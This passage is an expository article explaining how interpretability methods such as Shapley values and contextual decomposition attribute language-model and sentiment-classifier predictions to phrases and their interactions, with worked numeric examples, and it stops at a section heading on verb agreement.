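# Hypothesis-driven and data-driven explanation of phrase interactions in neural language models

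## What does it mean to explain a prediction by phrases and interactions?

A neural language model reads a stretch of text and scores every word in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. An attribution method explains one of these scores after the model has computed it, by assigning parts of the score to parts of the input or of the model's internal computation. The most familiar attribution methods give each input word one number. Readers usually see these numbers as a heat map, with words that raised the score in one colour and words that lowered it in another.

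Scores for single words are not enough when words change each other's effect. "Interesting" is praise and "not interesting" is a complaint, but neither word alone reveals the complaint. An explanation has to score the phrase as a whole, or the interaction between its words, meaning the part of the effect that appears only when both are present. Researchers have proposed many ways to compute such scores. Much of the disagreement between these methods comes from how they divide a joint effect between the two words.

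### Logits and sentiment scores

A logit is the raw score a model gives a word. The network's last layer produces a vector of numbers, and a final matrix turns that vector into one logit per vocabulary word. Some models then add an intercept, a constant that does not depend on the input. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities (*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, 2023). Attribution methods mostly work on logits because the matrix step is linear. If the last vector is a sum of two parts, so is the logit, whereas probabilities do not split this way. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit of 3.1 for "is" means little without the logit for "are" to compare it with.

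Logit differences can also reveal effects that the model's final answer does not show. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces 648 pairs of prompts that differ only by a negation, each with two candidate answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct answer the higher logit on 50.5% of the negated prompts, which is about chance. But the negation shifted the logit difference towards the correct answer in 97.4% of the pairs, so the model usually responded to the negation even when it answered incorrectly.

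A sentiment classifier differs from a language model in its last step, where it scores a few classes instead of a whole vocabulary. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, trained such classifiers to label film reviews and Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Subtracting the negative score from the positive score leaves a single number per review. A phrase's contribution to that number is easy to read, because a contribution above zero pushes towards "positive". In a language model, the same phrase makes a separate contribution to the logit of every word in the vocabulary, which is one reason so many examples in this field come from sentiment classification.

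### How one word affects another inside the network

Murdoch and colleagues' classifiers were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a memory along. At each step the network computes some new content and several gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ multiplies the old memory $c_{t-1}$, the input gate $i_t$ multiplies the new content $g_t$, and the sum is the new memory:

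$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. An output gate then multiplies what the memory passes on. Gates and content both depend on the current word and everything before it, so these products combine information from different words. Suppose the gate and the content were each the sum of a part from "not" and a part from "interesting". Their product would have one term from "not" alone, one from "interesting" alone, and two that multiply a part from one word by a part from the other. Real gates first pass the sum through a nonlinear function, which makes the terms harder to separate, but the mixed terms are still there and we have to decide how to assign them.

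A transformer, the architecture behind current large language models, keeps one vector for each position in the text and updates all of them layer by layer. In an attention step, the model compares each position's "query" with the "keys" of the positions it can attend to, then uses the resulting weights to add a mix of their "values" to the position's vector. A small network called an MLP then processes each position separately. *Sightline* (2026) notes that attention is therefore the only operation that carries information between positions, except in hybrid models, where state-space layers also do this. Transformers also form products, because an attention weight that depends on one word multiplies a value from another, and the MLP can combine the information that attention has brought to a position.

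Zhou and colleagues traced this for negation in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Attention first carries the representation of "not" to the position of the negated word, and attention in the middle layers moves a combined representation of the phrase to the output position. They contrast this with a prompt like "The Colosseum is in the country of", where "Colosseum" and "country" each independently favour "Italy". By itself, "not" favours no particular answer, because it can attach to any concept.

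### A worked example

Suppose a sentiment classifier receives the two-word input "not interesting". Measuring the effect of "not" alone requires replacing "interesting" with a neutral input called the baseline, often a vector of zeros or a padding symbol. In this example, with invented numbers, the score is 0 when both words are replaced, −0.2 with "not" alone, +0.8 with "interesting" alone, and −0.6 with both words present.

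The *group contribution* of the phrase is the total score credited to its words taken together, here −0.6. The *interaction surplus* is what remains after subtracting the contributions of the members taken separately: −0.6 − (−0.2) − 0.8 = −1.2. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, writes the same subtraction with four terms, so that it also holds when the baseline score is not zero:

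$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{neither})$$

Here $v$ is the model's score when only the named words are present.

A *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, instead gives every word a single number. Add the words one at a time, record how much each changes the score on arrival, and average over all possible orders. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that make contributions add up to the prediction, give the formula for $d$ features as

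$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

where $\pi$ runs over the orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$. Two words have only two orders. If "not" arrives first, it changes the score by −0.2, and "interesting" then changes it by −0.4. If "interesting" arrives first, it adds 0.8, and "not" then takes away 1.4. The averages are −0.8 for "not" and +0.2 for "interesting". (For long inputs the exact calculation is hopeless: twenty words already have about a million subsets.)

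The two values add up to −0.6, as they should. Still, something has gone missing. "Interesting" raises the score by 0.8 when it stands alone and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is there, so its effect reverses. Its Shapley value of +0.2 is an average of those two effects and matches neither. A second invented network, in which the words do not interact at all, makes the loss plain:

| | Network A | Network B |
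|---|---|---|
| Score with "not" alone | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Score with "interesting" alone | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Score with both | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Shapley value of "not" | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Shapley value of "interesting" | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Interaction surplus | −1.2 | 0 |

The heat maps for A and B would be identical, although A reverses the meaning of a word and B only adds two numbers. The Shapley calculation splits the surplus equally between the two words, which makes it indistinguishable from what each word contributed alone. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, likewise criticize word-level attribution in general for combining interactions with individual effects.

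Trained networks show the pattern too. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to two sentiment classifiers. DistilBERT, a small pre-trained transformer, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence. A convolutional network, an older design that processes short windows of words, classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. Their method, Integrated Hessians, measures how much one word changes the importance of another. It found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in the transformer, even though "bad" is negative by itself. In the convolutional network, it found mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad".

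### Two quantities under one name

The literature uses "interaction" for both the group contribution and the surplus, which can lead readers to misread results. When Murdoch and colleagues extract a "negation interaction" from a phrase such as "isn't very interesting", they compute a surplus by subtracting the scores of the negation and of the negated part from the score of the whole phrase. Among the interaction methods that Jumelet and Zuidema compare, Group Ablation computes a group contribution, which is the full score minus the score with a pair of words removed. Archipelago uses both, since it looks for non-additive effects to decide which words belong together and then scores each set by its group contribution. They also compare the Shapley interaction indices, which measure a surplus averaged over contexts.

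The difference matters most when words do not interact. Suppose "slow" contributes −0.4, "dull" −0.5, and the two together −0.9 (invented numbers). The group contribution is large, but the surplus is zero. A researcher who ranked word pairs by group contribution would put this pair near the top and might report that the network had learned to combine the two words, when it had only added their separate contributions.

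*IMPACT-VLA* interprets a positive surplus as a sign that two inputs complement each other and a negative surplus as a sign of redundancy or suppression. If "superb" and "excellent" score +0.8 each and +1.0 together, the surplus is −0.6, even though neither word negates the other. One has to check the separate scores to tell redundancy from reversal.

### The choice of baseline

Everything so far depends on what "absent" means. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a simple model that multiplies two inputs, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each input gets a credit of ½, but with the baseline (1, 0), the second input gets all the credit. Both answers are correct, because they measure changes from different starting points. Similarly, if the baseline for "not interesting" already contains "interesting", the score moves from +0.8 to −0.6, and "not" gets the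 whole change of −1.4.

Choosing a baseline is difficult for language because every word carries some meaning. When Murdoch and colleagues tested an existing method called integrated gradients, they settled on a row of full stops as the baseline after long experimentation and correspondence with the method's inventors. Jumelet and Zuidema warn that an input padded with zeros may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and that the model may behave erratically on it. One remedy is to draw the replacement words from real text, but this requires deciding whether they should fit the words that remain. Sarpong and Commey conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and the multiplication example is enough to show this.

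### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards for judging competing explanations of a prediction. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. For "This movie was not bad", a diagram joining "not" and "bad" into one positive unit would look right to any English speaker. It fits what Janizek and colleagues measured in the transformer, but it would be false of the convolutional network.

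For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who could already tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The system would help users make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but none of the highlights would accurately explain what the model did.

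They also point out that heat maps assume different parts of the input contribute independently. Negation violates this assumption. They advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree because, they argue, any explanation simplifies and will be wrong on some inputs. Methods do disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement arises because the methods use different baselines and therefore measure different things, so disagreement alone does not show which method is unfaithful.

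### Hypothesis-driven and data-driven methods

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, divide explanation methods into hypothesis-driven and data-driven ones. In a hypothesis-driven study, the researcher chooses a piece of information in advance and tests whether the model holds or uses it. The paper includes probes (small classifiers trained to read a particular property from a model's internal states) in this category, along with many ablation studies, which disable part of a system, and analyses that correlate a poorly understood model's representations with those of a better understood one.

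Jumelet and colleagues give the example of a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues on subject-verb agreement. An LSTM that will later have to choose between "is" and "are" must store whether the subject was singular or plural. Giulianelli and colleagues trained linear classifiers on every layer and gate to find where the network stores this information. They found that the network encodes it differently in different components and at different moments in the sentence. The experiment gave a clear answer, but Jumelet and colleagues argue that such work addresses only one hypothesis about one linguistic pattern at a time, and that each step requires a great deal of training and computation.

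Data-driven methods compute contributions from the model's run on an input, without choosing a property to look for beforehand. Jumelet and colleagues include gradient-based methods in this group, among them layer-wise relevance propagation, which Arras and colleagues adapted to LSTMs in 2017. This method runs the network forward, keeps only the output score of interest, and passes that score backwards to the words. It passes none of the score to the gates, so a word gets no credit for opening or closing a gate. Jumelet and colleagues object more broadly that scores summed per word show whether a word pushed in the right or wrong direction but give little insight into how word meanings combine.

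Other surveys classify methods differently. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates probing, attribution and causal intervention, which puts probes and ablations in different groups. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, sort methods by whether they trace a prediction to training examples or to parts of the input. These schemes are useful for other purposes, but they do not separate methods by who chose the thing being measured, which is the distinction that matters for phrases.

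The 2019 distinction between hypothesis-driven and data-driven explanation is a matter of degree. Zhou and colleagues began with two hypotheses about negation: the model might suppress the words that fit the negated concept, or it might construct a representation of the whole negative phrase. To decide between them, they projected internal vectors onto the full vocabulary to see which words those vectors promoted, a step that doesn't fix the answer in advance. They found both mechanisms, with construction the more prominent. Jumelet and colleagues list contextual decomposition, the method of Murdoch and colleagues, as data-driven because it needs no extra training and works from the network's ordinary forward pass, but they also describe it as combining the strengths of both approaches. The method splits each internal state into a part credited to a chosen phrase and a remainder, and the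 researcher decides which products of the two parts count towards the phrase. A different decision gives the phrase a different score, even though the network and the sentence are the same.

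## How does contextual decomposition separate a phrase from its context?

Contextual decomposition (CD) takes a trained LSTM, a text and one phrase in that text, and returns a score for the phrase. Murdoch and colleagues compute this score by repeating the network's calculation with each internal state split into two parts, which always add up to the value the network computed. The inside part, β, holds what comes from the phrase alone, and the outside part, γ, holds everything else, including whatever depends on the phrase and its context together.

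CD grew out of cell decomposition, an earlier method that scored single words. Murdoch (2019) describes it in his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*. To check the method, he searched for phrases with consistently large scores and used them as the rules of a simple classifier. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film reviews with sentiment labels, the rules classified 76.2% of the reviews correctly, compared with 87.3% for the LSTM. One rule, for example, classified a review as positive because it contained "gets the job done", although the review goes on to call the film "a sleepy afternoon rental". The LSTM correctly classified that review as negative, so it had learned something about context that the list of phrases lacked.

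The full set of LSTM equations shows where words can influence each other:

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the output state after the previous word, the $W$s and $V$s are weight matrices, and the $b$s are intercepts. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1. CD splits the output state into $h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$ and the memory into $c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c$, with all four parts starting at zero. The matrix steps are easy to split because $V(\beta + \gamma) = V\beta + V\gamma$. The other steps are harder to split because σ and tanh do not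 distribute over a sum this way, and the gates multiply terms together.

### Splitting an activation function

Suppose the input to tanh is a sum of pieces, some from the phrase and some from elsewhere. If the pieces had a natural order, we could add them one at a time and credit each with the change it makes, as cell decomposition does. In CD the pieces are the current word, the two parts of the previous state and the intercept, and they all arrive at once. Murdoch and colleagues therefore average over every order:

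$$L_{\tanh}(y_k) = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\left[\tanh\Big(y_k + \sum_{j \in P_k^{\pi}} y_j\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{j \in P_k^{\pi}} y_j\Big)\right]$$

$N$ is the number of pieces, never more than four, and $P_k^{\pi}$ is the set of pieces that come before piece $k$ in the order π. With two pieces the formula for the first one reduces to

$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

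For example, a tanh might receive an input of 2 from the phrase and −1 from the context. Adding the phrase first changes the output from 0 to 0.964. Adding it second changes the output from −0.762 to 0.762, an increase of 1.523. The phrase's share is the average of these two changes, 1.244. The context changes the output by −0.762 when added first and −0.202 when added second, so its share is −0.482. The two shares add up to 0.762, which is tanh(1), the value the network computed.

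The phrase's share can be 1.244, even though tanh never exceeds 1, because it is an average of changes in tanh. The calculation is again the Shapley formula, applied to the pieces of one sum instead of the words of a sentence, with zero as the baseline. Murdoch and colleagues describe it as an approximation to Shapley values, though, which is right for the network as a whole. The formula divides the surplus equally, which is why the two networks in the earlier example looked alike. The surplus here is 0.762 − 0.964 + 0.762 = 0.559, and half of it goes into the phrase's share, so β is not quite "the phrase alone", even after a single activation function. With a context input of +1 instead of −1, the phrase's share would fall to 0.599. Later researchers objected to this dependence on context.

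For the sigmoid σ, the method must also decide which term receives a constant 0.5. Since tanh(0) is 0, the changes add up to the whole value of tanh, but σ(0) is 0.5, so for σ they add up only to σ(total) − 0.5. Murdoch and colleagues write only that the split for σ follows "analogously", and that results improved when they put the intercept first in every order. INK Lab's repository *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), from the University of Southern California, contains an adapted copy of the code that still carries Murdoch's 2018 licence notice. In this copy, the intercept b receives the 0.5, because its share is σ(b), not σ(b) − σ(0).

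For example, let the phrase input be 2, the context input −1 and the intercept 1. Contextual decomposition assigns σ(1) = 0.731 to the intercept, which includes the σ(0) = 0.5 that would remain if the intercept were zero. It then computes how much the phrase and the context each change the output, averaged over the two orders in which they can be added. This gives 0.301 for the phrase and −0.151 for the context. The three contributions sum to σ(2) = 0.881.

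Putting the intercept first keeps its share the same whatever the words are. The phrase and the context are then measured from the state the gate would be in with no input, which seems a more sensible starting point than zero. Murdoch and colleagues do not make this argument, and they report the improvement without giving figures for the alternative.

The INK Lab copy also departs from the published formula in a less visible way. It adds the current word's input to the phrase's part of the previous state before splitting, which leaves three pieces instead of four. This changes the phrase's share, even though both of the combined pieces belong to the phrase. For example, two phrase inputs of 1 each receive a total of 1.337 when they are split separately against a context input of −1, but 1.244, as before, when they are first added into a single input of 2.

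### Sorting the products

Once every gate is a sum, multiplying two gates out is ordinary algebra. When the current word belongs to the phrase, $i_t$ and $g_t$ each have four pieces, so their product has sixteen terms. Murdoch and colleagues keep a term in β if it involves only the current word, the phrase's part of the previous state, and at most one intercept. Eight of the sixteen terms qualify. Seven of the others involve the context, and the eighth multiplies one intercept by the other. To write them compactly, let $i^x$, $i^\beta$ and $i^b$ be the pieces of the input gate that come from the current word, the phrase's part of the previous state and the intercept, and name the pieces of $g_t$ and $f_t$ in the same way. The phrase's part of the new content is then

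$$\beta_t^u = (i^x + i^\beta + i^b) \odot (g^x + g^\beta + g^b) - i^b \odot g^b$$

The subtraction at the end removes the product of the two intercepts. The INK Lab copy also treats this term differently, counting it towards the phrase whenever the current word is in the phrase. Such decisions are easy to overlook among sixteen terms, and other rules for which terms count towards the phrase are possible.

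A network with a single memory unit can illustrate the sorting. Suppose the text is "not interesting" and the phrase in focus is "interesting". Both functions use the numbers from above: "interesting" contributes an input of 2 and "not" contributes −1. The input gate has an intercept of 1, and the new content has no intercept. The example applies the method's actual arithmetic to these invented numbers.

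| Piece of the input gate | Piece of the new content | Product | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "interesting" (0.301) | "interesting" (1.244) | 0.375 | β |
| intercept (0.731) | "interesting" (1.244) | 0.909 | β |
| "not" (−0.151) | "interesting" (1.244) | −0.188 | γ |
| "interesting" (0.301) | "not" (−0.482) | −0.145 | γ |
| intercept (0.731) | "not" (−0.482) | −0.352 | γ |
| "not" (−0.151) | "not" (−0.482) | 0.073 | γ |

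The inside terms sum to 1.284 and the outside terms to −0.613, for a total of 0.671, the product that the network computed. Most of the phrase's credit comes from the row with the intercept, so in this example the split depends heavily on the rule that admits one intercept. The third and fourth rows are the interaction between the two words, and the method assigns both to the context.

The forget gate multiplies the old memory, which already consists of two parts. The phrase keeps whatever its own memory retains through the phrase's pieces of the gate and the intercept:

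$$\beta_t^f = (f^x + f^\beta + f^b) \odot \beta_{t-1}^c$$

All other terms are assigned to γ. The phrase's part of the new memory is $\beta_t^c = \beta_t^f + \beta_t^u$. The calculation then moves on to the next word.

For words before or after the phrase, the rule is the same, except that the current word counts as context. This affects how long the phrase's contribution stays in β. Suppose that after the phrase each new word opens the forget gate to 0.95, that the intercept's share is 0.73, and that the phrase's own state adds nothing to the gate. At each step, β then keeps 73% of its memory of the phrase, and another 22% moves to γ because later words kept the gate open. After ten words the network still has 60% of the original memory, but only about 4% of it is in β. If the intercept's share did not include the constant 0.5, β would be down to about 1% after three words. The choice to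 include the constant, which the paper does not discuss, therefore has a large effect on the scores of phrases early in a text.

### From the last state to a score

The memory then passes through a second tanh, this time with only two pieces to split, and then through the output gate. In the "not interesting" example, suppose the memory left by "not" was −0.9 and the forget gate is 0.9. Their product adds −0.81 to the context's part, so the memory is now 1.284 from the phrase and −1.423 from the context. The averaged split of tanh gives 0.805 to the phrase and −0.943 to the context.

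Murdoch and colleagues leave the output gate whole and multiply both parts by it:

$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta_t^c), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma_t^c)$$

Contextual decomposition does not split the output gate, because splitting it in the same way as the forget gate did not improve the results. The INK Lab copy of the code still contains the lines that would split it, commented out. The gate's value depends on the whole text up to that point, so the context can still scale β up or down at every step.

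After the last word $T$, the final matrix $W$ turns the state into logits, and the phrase's score is $W\beta_T$. If the output gate in the example is 0.5 and the final weight is 2, "interesting" scores +0.80, the context scores −0.94, and the logit is −0.14. CD is meant to give explanations like this one, in which a positive word appears in a negative text and the context accounts for the difference.

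A comment in the code suggests checking that the two scores add up to the model's output, apart from the last layer's intercept. This helps catch programming errors, but it cannot show that each term is assigned to the right score, because the total would be the same if every interaction went to β instead of γ.

Contextual decomposition needs a separate forward pass through the text for each phrase. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) counts $T$ passes to score each word in a text of $T$ words, and describes this as computationally demanding. Scoring every unbroken phrase in a forty-word review would take 820 passes. This is manageable for one short review, but it means someone usually has to choose which phrases to examine.

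### The sentiment experiments

In 2018 no standard test for phrase scores existed, so Murdoch and colleagues built several. They used two LSTM classifiers. The SST model had 87.2% accuracy on film reviews of 2 to 52 words. The Yelp model had a 4.6% error rate on business reviews, with four or five stars counted as positive and one or two as negative. Yelp reviews average 160 words, but the interpretation tests used only those of up to 40 words to limit computation. If β loses early phrases, as the arithmetic above suggests, longer reviews would have been a harder test.

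Contextual decomposition (CD) was compared with cell decomposition and three other methods. One multiplies each word's vector by the gradient of the output with respect to that vector. Leave-one-out replaces a word's vector with zeros and records the change in the output. Integrated gradients sums gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual input.

Murdoch and colleagues first tested whether the scores for single words were reasonable. They trained logistic regression models, which give every word a fixed coefficient and add the coefficients up, and correlated these coefficients with the scores that each method extracted from the LSTM. They later tested whether a method could recognize a long phrase that goes against the rest of its review. They searched SST for reviews containing a phrase with the opposite label, between one and two thirds as long as the review. One such review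 begins "It's easy to love Robin Tunney" and ends by complaining about her choices. They compared the scores of the positive phrases with those of the negative ones using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the positive phrases never tend to score higher and 1 if the groups do not overlap.

| Method | Word correlation, SST | Word correlation, Yelp | Separation of opposing phrases, SST |
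|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

CD ranks first in two columns and second in the third, single words on Yelp, behind its predecessor, cell decomposition. The order of the other methods changes a lot from test to test. Gradient times input has the lowest word correlations on both datasets but ranks second at separating phrases. Cell decomposition fails the phrase test because it tends to score negative phrases higher than positive ones. Integrated gradients scores 87% of the positive phrases as negative. Three of the methods (all but leave-one-out and CD) compute phrase scores by adding up word scores, and evidently good word scores don't always add up to good phrase scores.

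The best-known example is the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a Yelp review. "Favorite" is a strongly positive word, with a logistic regression coefficient in the 93rd percentile, but the other methods scored it as neutral or negative in this phrase. CD gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. To test whether this was typical, Murdoch and colleagues searched the Yelp data for phrases of up to five words with strong sentiment that contained a shorter phrase with the opposite sentiment. Yelp has no labels for phrases, so they used a logistic regression on short word sequences to estimate sentiment. Every method except CD gave the positive and negative subphrases nearly identical distributions of scores.

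### Negation

The negation experiment comes closest to measuring an interaction. Murdoch and colleagues searched the SST training set for phrases of fewer than ten words made up of a negation followed by something positive or negative. They identified negations using a list of eleven words, including "not", "never", "lacks" and "nowhere". They scored the negation in each phrase by its interaction surplus, which is the phrase's CD score minus the scores of its two parts.

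In the table of products, the two terms that mix the words, −0.188 and −0.145, count as outside when either "interesting" or "not" is in focus alone. They count as inside only when the whole phrase is in focus. At this step of the calculation, the subtraction therefore leaves their sum, −0.333.

CD does not recover every kind of interaction. Suppose two words met only inside one tanh, with inputs of 2 and −1. Their CD scores would be 1.244 and −0.482, which add up to the pair's joint score of 0.762, so the surplus would be zero. Measured with a zero baseline, the surplus would be 0.559, but CD's averaged split divides that amount between the two words. CD's interaction scores thus largely reflect the gate products and may understate interactions in the activation functions.

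On the real LSTM, the interaction scores for positive negations such as "isn't a bad film" were clearly separate from those for negative negations such as "isn't very interesting". Both groups also lay at the outer edges of the distribution for all phrases of fewer than five words, so negation stood out from ordinary word combinations. Leave-one-out, the only other method in the comparison that can produce such scores, showed some of the same pattern, but its scores for the two groups overlapped around zero. The results are plotted without a summary statistic, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

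Because $\beta_T$ is a vector, it can also represent the phrase. Murdoch and colleagues averaged these vectors over all occurrences of each word and two-part interaction, then looked for nearest neighbours. The neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", and those of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging". They describe this evidence as anecdotal, but it suggests that the network treats different negations in similar ways.

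### Agreement with a linear model and with people

Murdoch and colleagues justify the first test on the grounds that people generally treat logistic regression coefficients as a gold standard for interpretability when the model is accurate enough. Their bag-of-words model scored 83.2% on SST, four points below the LSTM. Two models that perform similarly on the same task probably use many words in similar ways, so scores unrelated to the coefficients would need an explanation.

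But the coefficients describe a different model. Logistic regression gives "favorite" the same weight everywhere, while LSTMs are used because they can treat a word differently depending on its context. A faithful method should therefore disagree with the coefficients wherever the LSTM has learned to do this. Nobody knows how often that happens, so nobody knows what correlation a perfect method would have, except that it would not be 1 unless the LSTM had learned nothing about context. The difference between 0.758 and 0.724 on SST is therefore only a weak reason to prefer CD to integrated gradients, as is the Yelp result for preferring cell decomposition to CD.

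Human labels raise a similar problem. The SST labels record what people think a phrase expresses, so agreement with them shows that an explanation is plausible. It is also some evidence that the explanation is faithful, because the LSTM predicts the labels of whole reviews well and so probably interprets many phrases as people do. But a network can reach the right answer in a way that people would not, and a method that described this process correctly would then agree poorly with the labels.

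"Used to be my favorite" illustrates the difficulty. In Network A of the earlier example, "interesting" lowered the score once "not" was present. If the Yelp model works like that, removing "favorite" from the phrase would make the review less negative, and leave-one-out would be right to give the word a negative score. CD instead measures what "favorite" contributes once its interactions with "used to be" are assigned to the context, so a positive score is much less surprising. The heat maps may differ because the methods measure different things, not because four of them are wrong. Murdoch and colleagues do show that CD's result is closer to how people would describe the sentence, which is useful if one wants that description.

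A network trained on a task with a known solution offers a better check. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) used the task of adding numbers, where a good method should give each number a score proportional to its size. CD's scores had a correlation of almost one with the numbers, and three other methods also passed, including simple gradient times input. But addition does not depend on the order of the inputs, and no input changes the effect of another, so the test provides little evidence about whether CD assigns interaction terms correctly.

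## Who decides which interactions belong to the phrase, and does the choice change the findings?

Murdoch and colleagues assigned every product that mixes phrase and context to the context. The LSTM's equations don't require this choice, and Jumelet and colleagues let the researcher change it. Their method, Generalised Contextual Decomposition (GCD), follows much the same recursion as the original but also takes an interaction set, a list of the product terms that count as inside the phrase. Researchers can use this list to test a hypothesis. For example, someone who suspects that a model's constants account for most of its output can write one list that includes the constants and another that leaves them out, and then compare the scores.

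The network they studied is a language model that Gulordava and colleagues released in 2018, an LSTM with two layers of 650 units trained on Wikipedia text. They wanted to know how it chooses between a singular and a plural verb, and between "he" and "she". (They report similar results for a second LSTM, from Józefowicz and colleagues.)

### Fifteen products

Before any splitting, GCD adds the current word to β if the word belongs to the phrase, and to γ otherwise. Each gate therefore has three parts, from the phrase, the context and the intercept. The new content has the same three parts, but the old memory has only the phrase and context parts. Multiplying the forget gate by the old memory gives 3 × 2 = 6 products, and multiplying the input gate by the new content gives 3 × 3 = 9, for a total of 15.

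The original rule assigns five of the fifteen interactions to the phrase, two from the forget gate and three from the input gate, and the other ten to the context. The three from the input gate were counted earlier as eight terms, before the current word and the previous state were merged.

Jumelet and colleagues object that this discards information that comes from the phrase. In "The boys near the car greet", the form of the verb depends only on "boys". But the words in between affect when the model should use that information, since a verb shouldn't come right after "near". If "near the car" helps hold a gate open, the original rule attributes to the context any information from "boys" that passes through that part of the gate.

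They therefore assign a product to the phrase when its content comes from the phrase and its gate value comes from the context. They exclude the reverse case, where content from the context passes through a gate that the phrase helped to open, because "boys" would then get credit for the singular number of "car". This asymmetry follows Arras and colleagues' version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives gates no credit.

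### Three interaction sets

The set called IN is meant to capture what comes from the phrase. It contains the original five products and the two kinds with a context-driven gate. It also includes the product of two intercepts, but only while the current word belongs to the phrase, a rule taken from Singh and colleagues (2019). Write $f^\beta$, $f^\gamma$ and $f^b$ for the phrase, context and intercept parts of the forget gate, and likewise for the input gate $i$ and the new content $g$. The phrase's memory under IN then simplifies to

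$$\beta_t^c = f_t \odot \beta_{t-1}^c + i_t \odot g^\beta + i^\beta \odot g^b + i^b \odot g^b$$

where the last term applies only inside the phrase. The first term contains the whole forget gate, so the phrase keeps everything the network keeps. In the earlier ten-word example, where the original rule left about 4% of the phrase's memory in β, IN would leave the full 60% that the network still had.

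INTERCEPT\* tracks what the constants contribute. It assigns every input word to the context and starts β with the network's initial state, which Jumelet and colleagues regard as part of the model's built-in preference. It still counts products with a context-driven gate, so the words can strengthen or weaken the constants' contribution, but no word contributes content of its own. ¬INTERCEPT (read "no intercept") tracks the phrase again and drops every product that involves a constant, keeping only products of phrase with phrase and phrase content that passes through a context-driven gate.

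A single multiplication of input gate and new content shows how much the choice of list matters. In this invented example, the current word belongs to the phrase. The gate has parts of 0.4 from the phrase, 0.2 from the context and 0.1 from the intercept, and the content has parts of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 from the same three sources.

| Gate part | Content part | Product | Original rule | IN | ¬INTERCEPT |
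|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phrase | phrase | 0.20 | inside | inside | inside |
| phrase | context | −0.12 | | | |
| phrase | intercept | 0.04 | inside | inside | |
| context | phrase | 0.10 | | inside | inside |
| context | context | −0.06 | | | |
| context | intercept | 0.02 | | | |
| intercept | phrase | 0.05 | inside | inside | |
| intercept | context | −0.03 | | | |
| intercept | intercept | 0.01 | | inside | |
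| **Inside score** | | | **0.29** | **0.40** | **0.30** |

The nine products always add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the value the network computed. The inside score is larger than the total under all three rules, because the outside part is negative. INTERCEPT\* has no column because it moves the phrase's own words to the context, which changes the parts themselves.

Other lists are just as easy to write. If IN also included the reverse product of −0.12, the score would drop to 0.28. A rule that credited each product entirely to the owner of the content, as layer-wise relevance propagation does, would give 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The researcher cannot choose between these scores by arithmetic and has to choose based on what they take the phrase to be responsible for.

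A list of interactions that suits one construction can hide the interaction in another. IN suits agreement, where the subject supplies the content and other words control its timing. Negation may well work the other way round, with "not" changing the gate that "interesting" passes through. In the earlier table for "not interesting", "not" supplies the gate part of the product of −0.188. IN would move this product from the context to "interesting", which would lower the inside sum of "interesting" from 1.284 to 1.096 and give "not" no credit for the change.

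### Singular and plural verbs

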